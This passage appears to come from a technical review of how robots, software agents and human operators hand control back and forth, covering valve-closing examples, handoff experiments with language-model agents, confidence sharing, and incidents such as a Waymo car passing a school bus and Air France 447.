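| Acted for a reason | Took a detour because the walkway is unsafe | The robot goes back to the shorter route |
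| Set a new limit | Decided that valves 3 and 4 must stay closed until an inspection | The robot reopens one to test it |
| Corrected the robot | Slowed it down because the water was murky | The robot speeds up at once, or drives slowly on every later job |

In the original example, the robot is at valve 4 when it gets control back, and its task list still includes closing valves 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the short routes between these valves all use the walkway. The robot crosses it to reach valve 3, crosses back to valve 4, then crosses again to reach valve 5. The first two crossings are for work the operator has already finished. At valves 3 and 4, the robot may also strain the stem by trying to turn a closed valve further.

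The robot needs both the corrected task list and the corrected map. If it gets only the task list, it makes one dangerous crossing, to valve 5. If it gets only the map, it takes the long way round to valve 3 and back, and may miss the 20-minute deadline for valve 5.

### Assembly robots that watched for one change

The assembly robots of Sellner and colleagues, who ran the replay experiment, took control back without a report from the operator. The robots' software split most tasks into an action part, which did the work, and a monitoring part, which detected failure or completion. A person could take over either part and leave the other to the software.

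If the operator took over the crane to hold a connector still, the camera robot kept tracking the crane. Once the crane was in place, the software started the steps that depended on it. The robot with the arm brought up the beam, the camera robot turned to the beam's tip, and the crane stayed where it was. The operator could move the crane into place in any way because the software checked only the result.

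This worked as long as the operator did only the assigned task. If the operator did other tasks first, undid earlier work or changed the plan, the team lost coordination. Sellner and colleagues called the return of control an open research question. They wanted, but had not built, software that could recognise what the operator was doing, work out the operator's goals, track the effects on the structure, and make a new plan from whatever state the operator left.

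Their trials probably didn't test the weakness much, because the operators were two project members who knew the plan and had little reason to depart from it. Building one side of the square took an average of 437 to 492 seconds when the software had full autonomy or shared control with the operator, compared with 729 to 911 seconds under full teleoperation.

The software could also hand a task straight back to an operator who had just returned it. After each return, it again used past records to compare how long the operator and the robot would probably take, and it usually chose the operator again. It counted the return as a failed attempt, but one failure changes a long record very little. In a simplified version of the calculation, the success rate of an operator with 18 successes in 20 attempts would drop from 90% to 86% after one return.

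Sellner and colleagues considered two remedies. The operator could force the software to make the next attempt, which suits someone who is busy for a minute, although the software may prompt them again if that attempt fails. Or the operator could declare that they were entirely unwilling to do the task, which is useful when they can't do it at all, perhaps because the video has frozen.

Counting a returned task as a failure also distorted the performance records. The software started timing the robot at the switch. If an operator spent five minutes lining up a beam and then gave control back, the robot might push it in within 20 seconds and be recorded as very fast. Sellner and colleagues suggested basing each party's expected time on the earlier failures of both. Recording how much of the task was already done at the transfer would address the cause more directly.

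### Five ways to inform the robot

A designer can let the robot find out what changed, or have the operator tell it. The two methods have different drawbacks and typical errors.

| Method | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing again | Time to look, and perhaps to drive there | Misses what sensors can't show, or reverses a deliberate change |
| Inferring from the person's actions | Recorded data and computing | Picks the wrong explanation |
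| Asking questions | Interrupts the operator | Never asks about something the robot's records wrongly treat as settled |
| A structured form | Operator's time to fill it in | Has no field for an unusual fact |
| Free speech read by a language model | Computing time, and a check of the result | Misreads what the person meant |

### Sensing again

Some recent robots handle visible changes well. In *PRTS* (2026), a learned robot policy had finished assembling three gears when a person moved one back to its starting place. The policy detected the change and put the gear in again. *PRTS* reports consistent recovery in about five such trials per task. A comparison policy, π0, largely ignored such changes and kept replaying fixed phases of the task.

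A robot can also check before every action that the conditions for it still hold. The robot in *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) does this, and it completed its task in all 10 trials in which somebody moved an object or a grasp failed. After detecting a change, the software has to decide how much of the plan to alter. The assembly planner in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) replans when a human intervenes, changing as few of the robots' assignments as it can. This keeps the team stable, but the plan can retain an old assumption if no sensor contradicts it.

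Results are much worse in busier settings. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) added a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes. The person blocked the robot's way, moved objects, opened or closed fixtures, or worked nearby, and any contact with the person counted as a failure. The best of four learned policies succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the person and 20.8% with the person. When the person moved an object the robot needed, that policy succeeded in 7.1% of scenes.

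Chen and colleagues then had a language-model agent supervise the policy. The agent writes a small program that checks for particular changes and stops the robot when it detects one. On a real robot, each check took 0.24 seconds on average, against 4.3 seconds for a full decision by the agent, so the robot can stop long before the agent has decided what to do. In simulation, this supervision raised the best policy's success rate, but only to 38.7% overall and 26.2% for moved objects.

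Even perfect sensing would not show whether somebody made a change on purpose. The *PRTS* robot was right to put the gear back because its instructions still called for an assembled set. If a technician had removed the gear because it was cracked, putting it back would have been a mistake. In the pump room, a robot that notices valve 2 is open and closes it would undo the operator's work. The unsafe walkway, by contrast, may look sound to the robot's camera.

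### Inferring from what the person did

An operator's actions contain some information about their reasons, which the robot can use without any extra effort from the operator. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that earlier work mainly learned from a correction after it happened, rather than from why or when the person stepped in.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when eight people took over from a simulated robot they were supervising on three tasks. They tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while. On average, the robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. A robot that attributes a takeover to what it did just beforehand will therefore often be wrong.

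The corrections were also imperfect. In about 40,000 recorded steps under human control, the actions the robot eventually learned generally scored at least as well as the person's. Often the person and the robot had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore have the robot treat human actions as hints worth trying rather than as the correct answer. Their method's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

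This suits a robot that will practise a task many times, but it is a weak basis for a single return of control. If the pump-room operator takes a detour, the robot can't tell from one drive whether the walkway is unsafe or the operator wanted to look at a pipe.

### Asking, and deciding when to ask

A robot can ask about gaps in its records. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that avoids asking about things people have already taught it. If it knew who owns a cup but not where the cup belongs, it would ask only where the cup belongs. But the pump-room map lists the walkway as usable, so a robot that asks only about missing entries would never ask about it. A general question such as "Did you change or notice anything else?" would give the operator a chance to mention the walkway.

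The robot may also have to decide whether to believe what a person tells it. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, compare the expected loss from accepting the person's statement, rejecting it, inspecting the world, and asking the person again. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot gives the statement "valve 4 is closed" a 95% chance of being true. Wrongly accepting it loses 60 minutes, and wrongly rejecting it loses five.

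| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept it | 5% × 60 = 3 minutes |
| Reject it and go to close the valve | 95% × 5 = 4.75 minutes |
| Go and look | 4 minutes |
| Ask the operator to confirm | 1 minute, if the answer is reliable |

Asking takes the least time while the operator is still there. If the operator has moved on to another robot, the robot should accept the statement. If the statement were only 90% likely to be true, accepting it would add six minutes, and the robot should go and look instead.

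Cheng and colleagues tested their rule in a text-only household simulation, with computer-generated statements about where objects were. A version that also used knowledge of where objects are usually kept needed less checking and asking, and was right in 98.8% of 340 scenarios. The comparison with a similar rule that could ask but not inspect was inconclusive. No people took part, so the study can't show how often real operators' reports are wrong or how soon repeated questions annoy them.

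### Forms and free speech

A form gives the robot information that its software can use at once, such as "valve 4: closed", but filling it in takes the operator time. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025) studied robots that dismantle electric-car batteries. An expert took an average of 300 seconds to prepare a plan for three parts by hand, which included reviewing the detected parts and entering their coordinates. The researchers used this time as a rough baseline for a system that accepts ordinary language. An operator types which parts to remove, and a language model turns the request into an ordered plan for two robot arms. The operator can also interrupt the robots with a new request, and the software makes a new plan without restarting.

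They tried 600 requests on 200 real scenes. A single run of the model produced a fully correct plan 76.1% of the time, in an average of 5.6 seconds. Running the model six times, having it choose among its answers, and filtering out any object that wasn't in the scene raised the figure to 82.4% but took 32.7 seconds. The filter can't detect when the model has misunderstood the request. The model was small enough to run on a desktop computer, so today's best models would probably do better. Even so, the operator should see how the robot has interpreted the request before it moves, as people did in Erdogan and colleagues' small usability trial.

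Those requests told the robots what to do next. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the more relevant case, in which the operator reports what has already happened. Twelve people worked with two robots that had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. When a robot failed to find or grasp something, it could ask for help. The operator then did the job by teleoperation and reported it in a sentence, for example that one robot had picked up a towel and put it on the other. A language model used this report to plan the next steps.

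The robots collected nothing on their own because they kept repeating failed actions, such as searching for an object they had dropped. They collected 1.6 pieces on average when people helped and sent reports, and people who teleoperated throughout collected 2.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone worked through the three arrangements in the same order. More importantly, people never helped without also sending a report, so the experiment can't separate the value of the report from the value of the help.

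Some participants typed instructions when robots needed them to take over, and Hasegawa and colleagues think the robots misinterpreted these instructions. A screen that separates "what I did" from "what you should do" might prevent some of this confusion.

### Once, or from now on

A correction such as "not that way" leaves unclear how long it applies. According to *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), many systems use a correction once and then discard it, so people have to repeat themselves in later sessions. The paper's system turns each correction into a short rule or piece of code, and consults the stored collection whenever it plans a new task. An earlier system, in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), also extracted reusable knowledge from corrections, and needed fewer corrections than the methods it was compared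 with.

The robot also has to store the correction in a form it can use when the layout changes. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), a resident corrects where a robot has put an object, and the software records the new position relative to two other objects. The experimenters then move those two objects to see whether the robot keeps the relationship. Fixed coordinates would be useless in the new layout. But the relationship is also a guess at what the resident meant, since they may only have wanted the object away from the edge of the table.

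Lasting rules need a way to end. *CarryOn* (2026) tested whether a robot assistant chose the right task when someone asked for a sandwich. The robot chose correctly in all 24 trials when the person's dietary preference came from an earlier conversation, but in only 20 of 24 after the person had changed that preference. The four errors could be due to chance, but a system that has stored both an old and a new preference has more opportunity to go wrong.

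In the pump room, a permanent ban on the walkway would send the robot the long way round for years after someone repaired the walkway. The return screen could therefore offer a choice of "this job only", "until someone lifts it" and "always". A safety limit should stay in force until someone lifts it, because dropping it too early could destroy the robot, while keeping it too long only wastes time. A change of speed or grip should normally end with the job.

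### Measured evidence from software agents

None of these robot studies compares a robot that received a report with one that didn't, after the same human work. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with software agents, in experiments where one language-model agent starts a job and another finishes it, with no human operator.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, published in June, interrupted an agent during 75 programming tasks. They stopped it after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if there was one. This gave 181 handoff points. At each point, they froze the repository, meaning the project's files, and gave it to a successor with one of four kinds of information:

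- the repository alone
- the raw trace, a full log of the first agent's commands, edits and results
- summary notes in ordinary prose
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as changed files, latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action

Three successor models each tried all four versions, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of agent events (individual actions and their results) and the share of tasks solved.

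| Information | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Summary notes | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work cut the number of events by 20–59% and the text it had to process by 42–63%. The raw trace reduced the total text even though it gave the successor about 87,000 characters at the start, compared with 10,000 for the notes. KC and Budathoki did not count the effort of writing the notes. The effect on tasks solved was smaller. It was statistically significant for all three models with the raw trace, but only for Devstral with either kind of notes.

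At 61 of the handoff points, the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid spoiling it. These cases are the closest parallel to valve 4. Devstral ended with a working solution in 77.0% of them when it had only the repository, and in 98.4% when it also had summary notes. The other two models gained less from the notes because they rarely spoiled finished work without them.

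Notes sometimes made performance worse. Gemma solved slightly fewer unfinished tasks with either kind of notes than with none. In individual runs, KC and Budathoki found notes that left out a crucial command or warning, and successors that relied on a mistaken interpretation. In one case, the structured notes left it unclear whether a test had passed. The successor given those notes failed, while those given the trace or the prose summary succeeded.

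*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger set of 1,039 tasks and tested six models that took over from another agent. It compared a structured note with an excerpt of the same length from the end of the first agent's transcript. On the 300 tasks that required finding the code relevant to a problem, the structured note helped all six models. The note preserved 93.0% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the excerpt preserved 12.6%.

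The other 739 tasks were artificial and involved continuing a conversation, a customer's order or a report on unfinished work. Structured notes raised the average score of five models and lowered that of the sixth. The share of tasks with every requirement met rose for all six, from 27.5–44.7% to 36.5–52.1%. But when Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match, structured notes did worse than the transcript on this measure for five of the six models, although four of those differences were within the margin of error.

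They also tested prose summaries and the full history with one model, GPT-5.4. Structured notes scored 92.8 out of 100, prose summaries 87.3 and the full history 94.5. Some of the summaries were cut short, but structured notes still led them by about three points on tasks this didn't affect. KC and Budathoki found almost no difference between the two kinds of notes, so the best format seems to depend on the task and the receiver.

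A receiver can also have the right information and fail to use it. Li and colleagues examined 19 order tasks in which the note clearly recorded that the first agent had already changed the customer's address. The receiver changed it again in only two of 114 runs, both on the same task. A robot's software can guard against this kind of error by checking the valve's recorded state immediately before the robot reaches for the valve, as well as when it makes the plan.

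### What carries over to robots

The most useful lesson is probably that the current state of the work is a poor substitute for an account of how it got there. An agent that took over with only the files had to rediscover what the first agent had tried, and a robot with only its camera is in a similar position. The robot should receive a list of finished work and failed attempts, and treat it as evidence to check where that takes little effort. KC and Budathoki gave their successor agents the same instruction.

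The effect sizes don't carry over to robots. A software agent can open every file, and nothing in a frozen repository changes during the handover. A robot can't check the walkway by opening a file, the water may rise while it waits, and it may have to drive across the room to rediscover a fact. Its mistakes are also harder to undo, since restoring a file is easier than straightening a valve stem. The receivers in these experiments could also all read prose, which many robots' planning software can't.

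The biggest difference is who writes the handover. A program turned the first agent's log, which included its own messages as well as its actions, into notes without any effort from a person. A teleoperation log records the operator's joystick movements but not the reasons for them.

It therefore seems sensible for the software to fill in what it can from the log and for the operator to add the rest. In the pump room, the log would show the arm turning valves 3 and 4 until they stopped, so the software can mark both as closed and ask the operator to confirm. The operator then only has to add that the walkway is unsafe until somebody repairs it, because the log can't contain that.

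## How incomplete handovers lead to wrong joint decisions

A joint decision depends on information or judgment from both the operator and the robot. If information is lost in the handover, the decision can be wrong even when both reason sensibly from what they have.

### Where the error enters

The table shows five ways for a handover to spoil a decision, using the pump room and some further invented details.

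| Fault in the handover | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The robot doesn't report that its arm still holds valve 3 | The operator reverses and bends the stem |
| A fact is out of date | The robot reports 30 cm of water, but the reading is ten minutes old and the depth is now 50 cm | The operator drives into water that is too deep for the electronics |
| A conclusion comes without its evidence | The robot reports "tracks have lost their grip", but a hose is jamming one track | The operator applies more power and pulls the hose tighter |
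| A question leaves out context | The robot asks "Is the walkway clear?" because it is about to cross | The operator sees nothing on the walkway and says yes, and it gives way |
| The receiver treats an answer as final | The operator says valve 4 is "closed, I think", and the software stores "closed" | The robot leaves, although its own sensor still detects flow through the valve |

The missing fact is an omission, something the receiving agent needed but did not get. The old depth reading is misinformation, which here means any false or outdated statement in a handover, whatever its cause.

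Sending more facts is a direct fix only for the omission. The depth reading needs a timestamp. The report about the tracks needs the observation behind it, such as the motor current, since a track motor usually works harder against a jam than when its track spins freely. The question about the walkway needs its purpose: "The robot weighs 60 kg and is about to cross. Will the walkway hold it?" The software needs a place to store "probably closed" and a rule for comparing that entry with the flow sensor's reading.

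One of these faults can also lead to another. A question asked without context tends to get a wrong answer, which does the most harm if the receiver treats it as final.

### Combining two opinions

Simple probability shows how much a one-word answer can lose. In this invented example, a driverless car has stopped near a school bus and its software can't settle whether the bus's stop signals are active. Before anyone looks, the two possibilities are equally likely. The car's sensor readings are nine times as likely if the signals are active as if they are not. A remote operator looks at a hazy picture and sees something that is three times as likely if the signals are *not* active. To combine the two, multiply the odds:

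odds that the signals are active = prior odds × robot's evidence × operator's evidence = 1 × 9 × 1/3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.

| Evidence used | Odds of active to not active | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's only | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Operator's only | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Both, if independent | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The operator's "no" is a reasonable reading of the picture, but if the car simply adopts it, the joint decision rests on the weaker evidence and discards the stronger. The operator could have prevented this by saying "probably not", if the software could take the "probably" into account.

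The right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly passing the bus is 20 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever the chance of active signals is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Even on the operator's evidence alone, the chance is 25%, so the car should wait, but a flat "no" from the operator would lead it to treat that chance as zero.

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. An operator who looks through the robot's camera may be misled by the same glare that misled the software. Agreement between the operator and the software is then weaker evidence than it would appear from multiplying the odds.

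### Counting the same evidence twice

The opposite mistake is to use the robot's evidence more than once. Suppose the screen shows the operator the car's estimate along with the picture. The operator combines the two correctly and reports odds of 3 to 1 that the signals are active. If the software treats these odds as independent of its own evidence and multiplies in its 9 to 1 again, it gets 27 to 1, or 96%, when the correct figure is 75%.

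In this case the mistake only makes the car more willing to wait, but it becomes dangerous when the evidence is reversed. If the robot's evidence favours "not active" by 9 to 1 and the operator's favours "active" by 3 to 1, the correct probability that the signals are active is 25%. Counting the robot's evidence twice cuts it to 3.6%, which is below the 5% limit, so the car drives past the bus.

A designer can avoid this by recording whether the operator saw the robot's verdict before answering. If the operator did, the software should treat the answer as a joint verdict and use it in place of the robot's; otherwise, it can combine the two. Few operators could put a ratio on the evidence in a hazy picture, but they could choose between "sure", "probably" and "can't tell", and the designer could use past answers to work out how much weight to give each choice.

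### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the helper answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

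The Waymo car kept control throughout. The helper supplied one wrong fact, and the car's software made the decision to drive on.

The NTSB has not said what the helper could see, so the reason for the wrong answer is unknown. Outdated information from a slow connection, a possibility raised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, seems an unlikely cause. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus apparently had its signals on from the time the car stopped until after it left, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. A blocked view, or a still picture taken between two flashes with the stop arms hidden, would be more plausible, but no public evidence supports either.

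The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. As quoted, it also leaves out what the car had detected and what it would do after a "No", although the helper's screen may have shown more. A fuller request could read, "Car has stopped for a possible school bus and will pass if the signals are off. Red lights and stop arms: on, off or can't tell?" A few seconds of video would show flashing lights better than a still picture.

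The other traffic may also have played a part. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to ask the helper, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Whether the passing cars had this influence matters because drivers passing a bus are weak evidence that its signals are off. If that evidence swayed both the car's software and the helper, the two judgments weren't independent.

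### Why the right to reject advice may not help

All seven companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works best on advice that the car can check. In a letter the office published, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist, whom its sensors could detect, was about to enter the route. Waymo (2024) also describes helpers who propose a path for a car on a blocked street, which the car's software evaluates before following the path.

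An answer about a bus's signals is harder to check, because it supplies the fact that was uncertain. Collision avoidance won't reject a wrong answer either, because the road beside a stopped bus can be empty when driving along it is still illegal and may endanger a child who steps out a moment later. To reject a wrong answer, the software has to keep its own evidence about the signals and compare the answer with it, as in the probability example. The NTSB has not said how strongly the car's sensors indicated active signals, or how the software weighed the reply.

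Waymo's letter also says that a car may ask for help as an extra precaution, even when it could proceed confidently. Helpers therefore can't tell from the request alone how confident the car is. A car whose evidence favors one answer 9 to 1 could send the same question as a car whose evidence favors neither. Showing helpers the car's confidence would help, but it could influence their answers.

### Software faults and later findings

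Waymo cars had passed school buses before because of a software change rather than a wrong answer from a person. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, traces those incidents to an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

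The January incident came about two months later, so that fault should no longer have been present. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

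The helper's answer probably mattered in Austin, since the car moved off after receiving it, but it can't explain the whole series of violations. It may not fully explain even this one if the software was already likely to drive on. Waymo says it logs every exchange between a helper and a car, so engineers could use the log to rerun the scene in simulation with the answer "yes", with "can't tell" and with no answer. If the car stayed put in all three, the wrong answer was necessary for the mistake.

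The NTSB's account is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He argues that other companies can learn from findings in it that Waymo might otherwise have kept secret.

### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the automation gave control back to the pilots without indicating why. According to the July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with less protection against a stall, a loss of lift from the wings.

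The pilots got an alarm that the autopilot had disconnected and a series of messages about the consequences, but none about the airspeed readings being unreliable, although the flight computers had detected that the readings disagreed. The pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

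A message such as "airspeed unreliable" would have pointed the crew to the right procedure, and the BEA listed the lack of a clear display of the disagreement between airspeed readings as a factor in the accident. But the missing message explains only part of what happened. Within about 15 seconds, the other pilot remarked that they had lost the speeds, so the crew had noticed the problem but still did not connect it with the procedure. A stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned a stall. The BEA also pointed to surprise, poor coordination and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

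The stall warning then became misleading. The warning system ignored very low airspeed readings, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A crew that trusted the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

### Telling missing information from other causes

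One way to judge how much a gap mattered is to imagine filling it while leaving everything else unchanged. The gap mattered only if the receiver lacked the fact, was likely to act on it, and still had time to do so. The missing message on Air France 447 meets these conditions for the first few seconds, when it might have prevented the climb. It is much less likely to have helped with the stall, because the crew had a loud warning and did not respond.

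The same caution applies to other accidents. The screens on the USS *John S. McCain* showed which station controlled the steering, so the crew had the information but did not notice it. The Predator B pilot did not know why his engine had stopped, but it had stopped because of a skipped checklist.

Published incident records seldom contain enough information to apply the test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 reported incidents in which software agents or chatbots failed the people who used or encountered them. They sorted the failures into 12 types, one of which is a failed intervention or handoff. They note that incident repositories record the interaction between person and machine less consistently than almost anything else. A typical report describes what the system did and what harm followed, but not what each side had been told.

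All 12 types occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the software worked mostly alone. Keeping a person involved therefore doesn't rule out any of these failures. But the incidents can't show how common each type is, because people report only some failures and nobody counts the handovers that go well.

### Sharing confidence

The probability example assumed that each side could say how sure it was. In 2025, researchers had 100 people each steer two simulated mobile robots through a navigation task, and compared individuals with pairs who made joint decisions by sharing their confidence. The pairs did better than their better member did alone (p < 0.0001). Most earlier experiments of this kind had used static tasks, in which people judged something without controlling it.

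The size of the benefit depended on how skilled and how well calibrated the two people were. People are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

Poor calibration can make an otherwise useful exchange harmful. Suppose an operator claims to be 90% sure that a valve is closed, but is right only 60% of the time when claiming that confidence. The robot's sensors indicate with 80% confidence that the valve is open, and they are right 80% of the time at that level. With even prior odds and independent evidence, using the operator's stated confidence gives odds of 9 to 4 that the valve is closed, or 69%. Using the operator's actual accuracy gives odds of 1.5 to 4, or 27%, so the joint decision follows the operator when it should follow the robot.

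The experiment paired people with people, so it doesn't show that a person and a robot would gain as much. A software confidence score may mean something quite different from a person's feeling of being sure. A designer can check both by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. This takes a lot of answers, and the results may not hold for a new operator or a new kind of valve.

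### A capable partner that reports too little

A robot that needs less help tends to give the operator fewer chances to learn what it is doing. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of this with 24 students at Delft University of Technology. Each student worked with a software partner to collect coloured blocks in a set order in a simulated nine-room building. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in their current room.

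Every participant tried four versions of the partner, with increasing autonomy. The partner never made a mistake in its assigned tasks, but it reported only that it had finished them.

| Version | What the student told the partner to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every single action, such as "go to room" or "pick up block" |
| 2 | Short combined actions, such as "go to and enter room" |
| 3 | Find or deliver a block of a certain colour |
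| 4 | Achieve the whole goal, with the partner making every choice |

As the partner's autonomy increased, students found it less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they also found it harder to follow what it was doing and to predict what it would do next. In version 4, the student and the partner spent more time carrying blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting effort, and the partner blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Only 17% of students thought version 4 made the best team, while 63% chose version 3.

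The effect on results is less certain. Average completion time stopped improving at the highest level of autonomy, but the differences between versions weren't statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues note that 83% of students were not at their fastest with version 4, but 75% would be expected if all four versions were equally good, so this is weak evidence that version 4 was worse. Students lost ten blocks in all, including five with version 4 and three with version 1, which is too few to support a conclusion.

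The experiment also didn't include a version 4 that reported its plans, so the extra collisions and duplicated work could have come from the partner's silence, from its freedom to choose blocks, or from both. Johnson and colleagues attribute them to the partner's opacity, which is plausible because a message such as "fetching the red block" would have let the student fetch a different one. The lesson for designers is that a robot with more freedom to make decisions needs to announce more of them.

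### Can more information make the decision worse?

The remedies so far each add a time, a reason, a confidence level or a plan to the handover, but the receiver has limited attention. In St. John and colleagues' aircraft experiment, a short list worked better than a full replay. Some remedies take up more attention than others. "Depth 30 cm, ten minutes old" takes hardly any longer to read than "depth 30 cm", but a confidence level for every reading could make a long report much longer.

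Information can also bias the receiver, and this is harder to avoid because a single word can do it. An operator who reads "signals off" before looking at the picture may look less carefully, or see what the label suggests. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people meant to check a system's recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny.

Hiding the robot's verdict also has a drawback, because the verdict is usually right. Suppose a robot sends 1,000 requests, each with a verdict, and 100 of the verdicts are wrong. Here are invented results for two ways of showing these requests to the operator.

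| | Operator answers before seeing the verdict | Operator sees the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts the operator fails to correct | 30 | 70 |
| Correct verdicts the operator wrongly overrules | 90 | 18 |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 88 |
| Total cost, if an uncorrected verdict is 20 times as bad as a wrong overruling | 690 | 1,418 |

Showing the verdict first leads to fewer mistakes overall but more of the serious kind, in which a wrong verdict goes uncorrected. With these numbers, it is better only if an uncorrected verdict does less than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong overruling. That might be true for a warehouse robot's query about which of two boxes to pick up, but not for a car's query about a school bus.

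A designer can get some of both benefits by asking for the operator's answer first and showing the robot's evidence only if the two disagree. In the example, they would disagree on 160 of the 1,000 requests, so 84% would need no second look. The second screen should show what the robot detected, such as a timestamped close-up of the stop arm. If it shows only "the robot disagrees", operators may learn to change their answer whenever it appears, and their first look would then have no effect on the decision.

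## Checking what a handover left out or got wrong

A designer can check a handover by comparing it with the true state of the job, or by giving it to a receiving agent and finding out what that agent knows and does. The comparison takes less effort and finds omissions and false statements directly. But it can't show which of them matter, because the receiver may notice a missing fact at once or never need it.

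### Merging the log with the person's report

The pump-room robot's log can't show that the walkway is unsafe, and the operator's report may leave out valve 4. Bishop and colleagues built software that merges two accounts of this kind, and tested it on their hospital-like computer game. It works in six steps:

1. Turn both accounts into short facts in the same format, such as "Lily is in room 1". Fixed rules do this for the log. For the person's report, a language model first rewrites the sentences to fit a set of templates.
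2. Match the names. If the report mentions "someone to the north", a language model tries to work out who in the log this is.
3. Compare the facts. A fact in the report can agree with the log, conflict with it or be new.
4. Keep a record of where each fact came from. If the accounts conflict, keep both versions and flag them.
5. Remove facts that later events have made outdated. "Lily needs medicine" goes once the log shows that she received it.
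6. Sort the remaining facts by room, and have a language model write the report from them.

Here is how the comparison might look for the pump room, with some further invented details.

| Subject | Robot's log | Operator's report | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve 3 | Arm turned it until it stopped, 14:31 | "Closed" | Closed (both sources) |
| Valve 4 | Arm turned it until it stopped, 14:38 | No mention | Closed (log only) |
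| Walkway | Nothing | "Unsafe" | Unsafe (operator only) |
| Valve 2 | Closed at 14:06, reopened at 14:35 | "Closed" | Conflict: open in the log, closed in the report |

For valve 2, the software drops the log entry from 14:06 because the one from 14:35 replaces it. That leaves a real conflict, which the operator can settle in a few seconds if the software prompts them before they leave.

The rules for removing outdated facts depend on the job, so a designer has to write new ones for each kind of robot. These rules can also introduce errors. For example, a rule that treats "turned until it stopped" as "closed" will wrongly mark a jammed valve as closed. The log in the game was always correct, but a designer can't assume that a robot's sensors will be.

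Bishop and colleagues' software kept the source of every fact but didn't show it in the finished reports. The researchers suggest listing confirmed facts, unconfirmed facts and unresolved conflicts separately. This is worth doing for a robot, since an operator who sees "closed (log only)" knows that nobody has confirmed it.

### Scoring a report by the searching it saves

Thirteen students each played the game for ten minutes, with a two-minute memory test halfway through. They had to fetch items for five patients and carry messages between characters in different rooms, and nobody had time to finish. They then each had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The log recorded movements and deliveries but no dialogue, so it could omit a patient's request that the player had heard.

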